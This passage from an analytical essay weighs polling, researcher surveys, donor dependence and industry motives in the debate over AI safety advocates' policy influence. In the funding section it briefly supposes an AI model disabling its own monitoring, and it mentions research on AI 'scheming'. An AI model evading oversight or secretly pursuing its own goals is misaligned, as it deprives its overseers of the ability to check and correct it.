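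Public concern is no more closely linked to news coverage. Between 2025 and early 2026, loss of human oversight fell from first to fifth among the risks in CARMA's news counts, but public concern about extinction did not fall.

YouGov first asked the question on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its letter, so the series could have missed a rise in concern caused by an early and fairly cheap campaign. The doubling in the share of people who named AI unprompted is equally consistent with such a campaign and with millions of people trying ChatGPT.

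A trend also cannot show what would have happened without the donors. Warnings may have kept concern from falling further as people got used to chatbots. A campaign can also work but have an effect too small for a poll to detect. If it reached a fifth of adults and turned 7% of them from unconcerned to concerned, national concern would rise by 1.4 points, which is less than the margin of error in a survey accurate to within 3.8 points.

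Sacks was talking about distrust of AI in general, and polls disagree on how it has changed. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, shortly before he spoke, and was 46% in spring 2026. But Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The fall came in the years when safety funding first grew quickly. Gallup also let people answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and about half did.

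### Worries with other sources

Most of what bothers people about AI is not extinction. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. These are the shares who were very concerned about other possible results of AI:

- misleading video and audio deepfakes, 63%
- less human oversight of decisions, 57%
- political propaganda, 56%
- loss of privacy, 54%
- more powerful surveillance states, 52%
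- the replacement of human jobs, 45%
- the reinforcement of society's biases, 37%

Only human oversight is close to the advocates' central message. This supports Matthew Adelstein's reply to Sacks that people mostly fear things the donors do not talk about. There is some overlap, since the Tarbell Center's fellows have written about deepfakes and data security, but so few reporters can hardly account for much of the public's concern. People had similar worries about older technology. When YouGov asked about technology in general in March 2026, 84% were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on privacy.

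Jobs are another source of concern. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%. The share who thought AI did more harm than good also rose most in this age group, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Many of them are looking for their first job, which could explain these changes better than warnings about extinction.

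The share of workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI has barely changed. YouGov put it at 35% in July 2023 and 36% in spring 2026. People seem to have become more pessimistic about the economy than about their own jobs, which suggests that they are learning about job losses from the news or from other people. Some of that news comes from the AI industry. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks AI executives' warnings about jobs and other risks added to anxieties that began with social media (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

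Britons are uneasy about AI too. In a survey of 2,000 people in April 2026, King's College London found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. An explanation based only on American politics would therefore be incomplete, though safety groups also campaign in Britain and may have contributed to the unease there.

### How wording moves the figures

The share of Americans who fear that AI will wipe out humanity can be 12% or 73%, depending on the question.

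| Question | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name three events that could cause extinction (named AI) | April 2023 | 12% |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? (very or somewhat) | April 2023 | 46% |
| Could AI someday threaten the existence of the human race? (yes) | August 2023 | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Pick up to three likeliest causes of extinction from a list (picked AI) | August 2025 | 16% |
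| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? (at least moderate) | September 2026 | 63% |
| How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? (very or somewhat) | September 2026 | 73% |

The 2025 figures are a good example. In June, 43% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. In August, YouGov (2025) offered people a list of possible causes of extinction, and only 16% put AI among the three likeliest. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% and an asteroid 22%. Opinion had probably changed little in seven weeks. Someone who fears nuclear war, climate change and pandemics most, and is also somewhat concerned about AI, belongs to the 43% but not to the 16%. (A zombie apocalypse got 3%, so not everyone was answering seriously.)

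Asking whether something "could" happen "someday" also raises the share of people who agree, because a person can agree while thinking it very unlikely. The August 2023 poll described in WIOD's *Poll* (2023) used this wording.

Another problem is that the word "concerned" is ambiguous. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that it can mean how worried people are given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think extinction would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably answer "very concerned" because extinction would be so bad.

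Asking people about only one danger also makes it seem important. YouGov followed up its first poll in 2023 by asking about other threats, and at least four of them worried more people than AI did.

Some poll answers suggest that people have no settled view. Android Central described an October 2025 poll in which most Americans expected AI to destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true, since AI would not need to surpass human intelligence to destroy humanity, but probably few respondents had this in mind.

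### After September 2026

Several pollsters ran surveys within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation and the president's attack on the warnings. *Politico* found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). The share who thought it almost certain was 17% among both Trump voters and Harris voters. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the source of the 73% in the table, which includes 38% who were very concerned.

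These results don't establish a rise from the spring's 45%, because no pollster had asked either question before and both wordings tend to produce higher numbers than YouGov's. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) links the *Politico* result to warnings from industry figures, which is plausible but needs an earlier poll to support it. Quinnipiac offers only one comparison over time. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March.

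YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A campaign that simply frightened people should have raised concern in both groups. Liberals may have become more suspicious of AI as Trump allied himself with the industry. That could have happened before September, since Democrats were already more likely than Republicans in March to fear that a technology would end humanity, by 46% to 37%. A poll taken the week after Trump's posts found a wider gap on a broader question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

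Even then, more people worried about human misuse of AI than about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so.

Large majorities wanted AI companies to be more careful. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than end it. In a poll by the research centre AP-NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and people had little confidence in either party to manage it (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported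 that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Most people already wanted more regulation before September, with 75% in favour in YouGov's spring survey.

### How much voters cared

People can hold an opinion on an issue without caring enough to vote on it. Pollsters call an issue's importance to voters its salience. Before September, a researcher speaking to the magazine The Argument worried that only a crisis would raise AI's salience. That month's events were close to a crisis, yet Hashim and colleagues reported that AI then ranked 22nd among voters' issues, about level with crime. A single ranking cannot show how far AI had risen.

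Two polls from the midterm elections differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from its exit poll that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. According to Mills, Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI was the main reason behind the vote for 1%, the lowest share of any option it offered. The gap is mostly due to wording, because a voter can have many major factors but only one main reason. Data centres also raise local questions about land, power and water that have little to do with extinction risk.

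When Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the same *Newsweek* event that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". He thought they were angry because the world seemed to be moving faster and slipping out of their control.

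## Whether the influence is out of proportion, and to what

Polls measure how many people share the advocates' worries, but not how much influence a group with those worries should have. In 2023, safety advocates held five of the 143 places (3.5%) at the Senate's second through ninth private AI forums. The table compares that share with five others.

| Comparison | Share | The advocates' 3.5% was |
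|---|---|---|
| Americans in the movement, supposing there are 100,000 | 0.03% | over 100 times as large |
| AI researchers whose main worry about AI is extinction (2024) | 3.4% | about equal |
| AI researchers whose main worry is either extinction or control of AI (2024) | up to 7.4% | about half as large |
| Americans very concerned that AI will end the human race (2026) | 18% | about a fifth as large |
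| Industry's share of the forums' first 108 guests (2023) | 41% | about a twelfth as large |

The surveys were done after the forums, so these comparisons are rough. But matching the dates would not eliminate a gap as large as the one between 0.03% and 41%, so anyone who calls the advocates' access excessive has to choose one row as the baseline and justify that choice.

### A small movement

Critics can most easily argue that the influence is out of proportion to the number of people involved. Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalist movement, drive the talk of AI catastrophe. The rationalist movement tries to improve people's reasoning and grew up around a web forum called LessWrong. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, as writing in 2024 that its ideas had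 heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. His examples include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who posted there early on.

Habryka has a reason to exaggerate his forum's importance. If he is right, though, the movement's largest effect may have been to inspire some of the people who built the technology it fears, a result most of the forum's members probably did not want. That would be a great deal of influence for a web forum.

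Advocates can reply that every campaign is smaller than the population, and that people can agree with a campaign without joining it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from lab employees published in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Its 1,171 signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Two nonprofits helped to organise the letter, but the employees signed voluntarily. If a small group openly persuades a large one, judging its influence against its membership counts that success against it. The objection that influence is out of proportion is stronger when a few people work in private, as Jeff Alstott of RAND did with his licensing plan.

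### Companies' money and voters' wishes

Safety advocates look weak in Washington compared with the AI industry, since no safety group is known to lobby the federal government on the scale of the large technology companies. Critics can answer that pro-regulation super PACs outspent their opponents in federal races, though much of that money came from Anthropic.

Comparing safety advocates' resources with industry's is a sensible way to judge whether the contest between them is fair, but it cannot show whether either side deserves its influence. For example, a company's lobbyist and a donor's grantee could be evenly matched and both get far more of a senator's time than the people who elected her.

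Public opinion supports each side on a different point. As Labow reported, most adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the disclosure laws that advocates have won fall well short of that. But AI ranked low among voters' issues, and people worry more about its other harms than about extinction. A politician who followed the majority on each question would probably pass stricter AI rules than the United States has, but she might spend very little time on AI if she divided her time according to what voters care about most.

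### What AI researchers believe

Advocates and critics can each cite a survey of thousands of AI researchers, and the two surveys seem to contradict each other.

Advocates cite a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It was conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures.

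Critics prefer the survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL). It asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and misinformation and lost jobs also came up much more often than existential risk. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

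Both results can be true. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team divided the answers, since it had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12%, more than any single category on the list. That sum may count some answers twice, and some of the answers about advanced AI expressed no fear of losing control. Combining malicious use with misuse would give an even larger group, around 20%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting for the UCL survey, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

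Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the earlier survey and asked researchers for predictions that nobody can make reliably. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He is quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* as saying that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many other sceptics declined for the same reason, the 5% figure is too high.

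Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the figure. It also makes the figure a weaker forecast, since people who have barely considered a question may say 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace advises readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

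She adds that 15% of the people she invited responded, compared with 4% for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give their own response rate as 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. The 4% figure counts only the 4,260 responses they analysed. Even with a 15% response rate, the people who didn't respond could think quite differently. Who answers can matter a lot: at a public event at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question as Grace's researchers, and their median was about 50%, ten times as high.

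Both large surveys came before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. The newest detailed forecasts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel that answered in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

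Opinion about policy may have moved further. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. How well the respondents represent the field depends on whom the survey reached, and they answered after a summer of alarming news.

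Experts in other fields are worried too. In a survey of national security practitioners reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*.

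The typical AI researcher's view is therefore close to that of advocates who say the chance of AI killing everyone is high enough for governments to prepare, but far from that of advocates who tell senators that AI probably will.

### If the danger is real

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the potential damage should decide how much attention a risk gets. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was nearer one in 100. Price argues that because wrongly dismissing AI's dangers could kill eight billion people, those who want to set the risk aside should have to meet a much higher standard of proof than those who want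 to take it seriously.

This strongly favours the advocates, as a rough calculation shows. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, so a 2% chance of losing that many amounts to 16 million deaths on average, and a 10% chance to 80 million. The largest safety donor expected to give a billion dollars in 2026, which looks small beside either number.

One objection is that this reasoning could justify any demand by invoking a big enough disaster, however improbable. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that it doesn't apply here because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the survey figures, but they are guesses, and the panel's estimate changes fivefold depending on how fast it assumes progress will be. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million gets 800 expected deaths, and could reasonably think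 malaria nets are a better use of the money. This measure can therefore convince only people who already accept an estimate close to the advocates'.

It also justifies attention to the danger, but not to any specific remedy. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a particular bill might not reduce it, and a pause in one country could increase it if development moved to less careful companies elsewhere.

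### Dependence on a few donors

A field that depends on a few donors can become narrow even if they never tell researchers what to work on. Suppose an unusual research idea has a 30% chance of appealing to any one funder. With a single funder, the idea goes unfunded 70% of the time, but with ten who decide independently, all ten would have to reject it, which happens only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). If all ten take advice from the same people, the chance that the idea goes unfunded moves back towards 70%. New donors therefore widen the field only if they have different views.

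Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a possible example. Many young safety researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In 2024, the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave another explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." But researchers may also have chosen the subject because it looked promising, and a subject can become fashionable even in a field with many funders.

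Defenders reply that funding does not settle whether a claim is true. This reply is strongest for claims that outsiders can check. If a grantee reports that an AI model disabled its own monitoring, a laboratory with other funding can run the same test. The reply is weaker for questions of judgement, such as which of 20 possible dangers deserves study. Every published study could be accurate, and the research as a whole could still overrepresent some dangers because nobody funded studies of the others.

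Grace defends her survey by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please funders. That is a fair answer to anyone who suspects her of shaping the results, but money for surveys about extinction would also be easy to find if donors' interests decided which questions researchers ask.

### A closed circle

Critics call AI safety research insular because the people who fund, do and judge it know each other too well. One example is Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher whom the Biden administration chose for its AI Safety Institute. He founded the organisation that METR grew out of, and according to Transformer he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Axios reported that he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Nothing in this is improper, but researchers who share offices, houses and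 friends may judge each other's work generously without noticing.

Transformer gives two examples of the possible downside. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with ape-language research from 50 years ago. They warned that a small, overlapping set of authors, worried about AI and convinced that superintelligence may be near, could read too much into what a model does.

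Defenders have several answers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is poor, and some overworked reviewers pass the job to ChatGPT. Until recently most academics considered the field "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, so its isolation was not entirely voluntary. So few people did the work that they were bound to know each other.

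The last answer is becoming less convincing, since applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, have risen roughly twentyfold over three years. The need for speed explains why people post drafts online, but not why they post them mainly where friends will read them, since a stranger can read a forum post just as quickly. When Krueger asked why safety researchers avoided mainstream venues, one reason he heard was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

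Outsiders may be badly informed as a result. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field thinks this lack of knowledge affects how they judge the risk, but their judgment could also affect what they know, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

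The main danger of insularity for policy is that it can make agreement look stronger than it is. An official who consults five safety researchers may think she has five independent opinions, even if all five learned the subject on the same forum from the same few writers.

### Whether doom is good for business

Critics say talk of extinction may benefit AI companies by attracting investors, delaying rules on present harms, or burdening smaller rivals.

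The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that warnings about AI's dangers also help companies attract investors. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published a long essay on those dangers, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. The article calls the essay a "pitch deck" that makes Anthropic sound both important and responsible. The timing is weak evidence, since deals this large usually take longer to negotiate and investors also look at sales. The article also doubts that hypocrisy explains everything. It argues that a company that stopped developing AI while others continued would lose its staff and investors to them, so an executive could be both sincerely frightened and unwilling to stop.

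In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the warnings delay regulation. He writes for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the harms of automated decisions. Tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. He says AI executives found a new method, exaggerating future harms until present ones seemed small. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who in September 2023 repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the AI Act.

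He also writes that official documents from before 2023, such as American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. The Obama White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* did mention extinction, but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. He is right that officials took the subject much more seriously after 2023. But the final AI Act added duties for the developers of the most powerful models, which would be an unexpected result for a strategy meant to protect them.

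The journalist Garrison Lovely set out the case against the business explanation in late 2024. The worry is older than the companies, since Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around the turn of the century, and Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence months before helping to found OpenAI. Lovely pointed out that most heads of the biggest technology companies dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, and his company's value still rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047.

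Lovely's evidence is strong against the idea that the industry as a whole invented the danger, but weaker against the suspicion that a few companies have used it. Nvidia sells chips that customers already want, whereas a young company without profits needs investors to believe it is building something enormous. Altman also began to play down the risk of extinction as OpenAI grew, which could equally mean that he changed his mind or that he no longer needed the story. Someone can also sincerely believe in the danger and later use it as a sales pitch.

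A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked the company's research for unflattering implications before publication. This suggests that OpenAI didn't expect frightening findings to be good for business. But it could still gain from a general warning about the power of future AI while losing customers over a specific flaw in a current product.

The argument about rivals' costs has changed since 2024. SB 1047 would have spared most start-ups, because it covered only very expensive models. By September 2026, AI executives were urging governments and competitors to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A general slowdown would reduce the leading companies' sales, but it could also stop others from catching up. Which effect is larger would depend on the details of the proposal.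 A ban on training anything stronger than today's best models would let rivals catch up, while strict limits on the computing power that each newcomer may buy would protect the leaders.

### Limited hours and limited grants

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias. Officials and donors have a harder choice, because an hour or a dollar spent on one problem cannot also go to another. Price accepts this and argues that limited resources are a reason to deal with near and distant risks together, since good regulation has to cover both.

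Whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms depends on how much total attention to AI grows. Suppose a Senate office spends 100 hours a year on AI, all on present harms. If warnings about extinction persuade the senator to double that time and give half of it to catastrophe, present harms still get 100 hours, and some other subject, perhaps farm policy, gets less. If the total stays at 100 hours and half goes to catastrophe, present harms get only 50.

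Critics usually have evidence only about the share of attention each issue gets. President Biden's executive order had three times as many requirements on safety and security as on bias and civil rights, but nobody knows whether the White House would have written more about bias if it had never heard warnings that AI could cause extinction. California offers some evidence that safety doesn't crowd out other issues, since the fight over SB 1047 did not stop Governor Newsom from signing many other AI bills in the same weeks.

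The two sets of problems also overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%. The causes the panel mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Someone inspecting the software in a power station would be working on both a present harm and a possible catastrophe.

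Whether philanthropic funding for AI safety displaces other AI research depends on where the money would have gone instead. Coefficient Giving's other large causes are global health and farm animals, so a dollar it moves into AI safety is more likely to come from those causes than from research on biased algorithms. Displacement is more likely where one institution funds both kinds of AI research. Universities are a better candidate than federal research agencies, which have shown limited interest in alignment. Saphra says that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and a student who spends six years on interpretability has less time to study discrimination.
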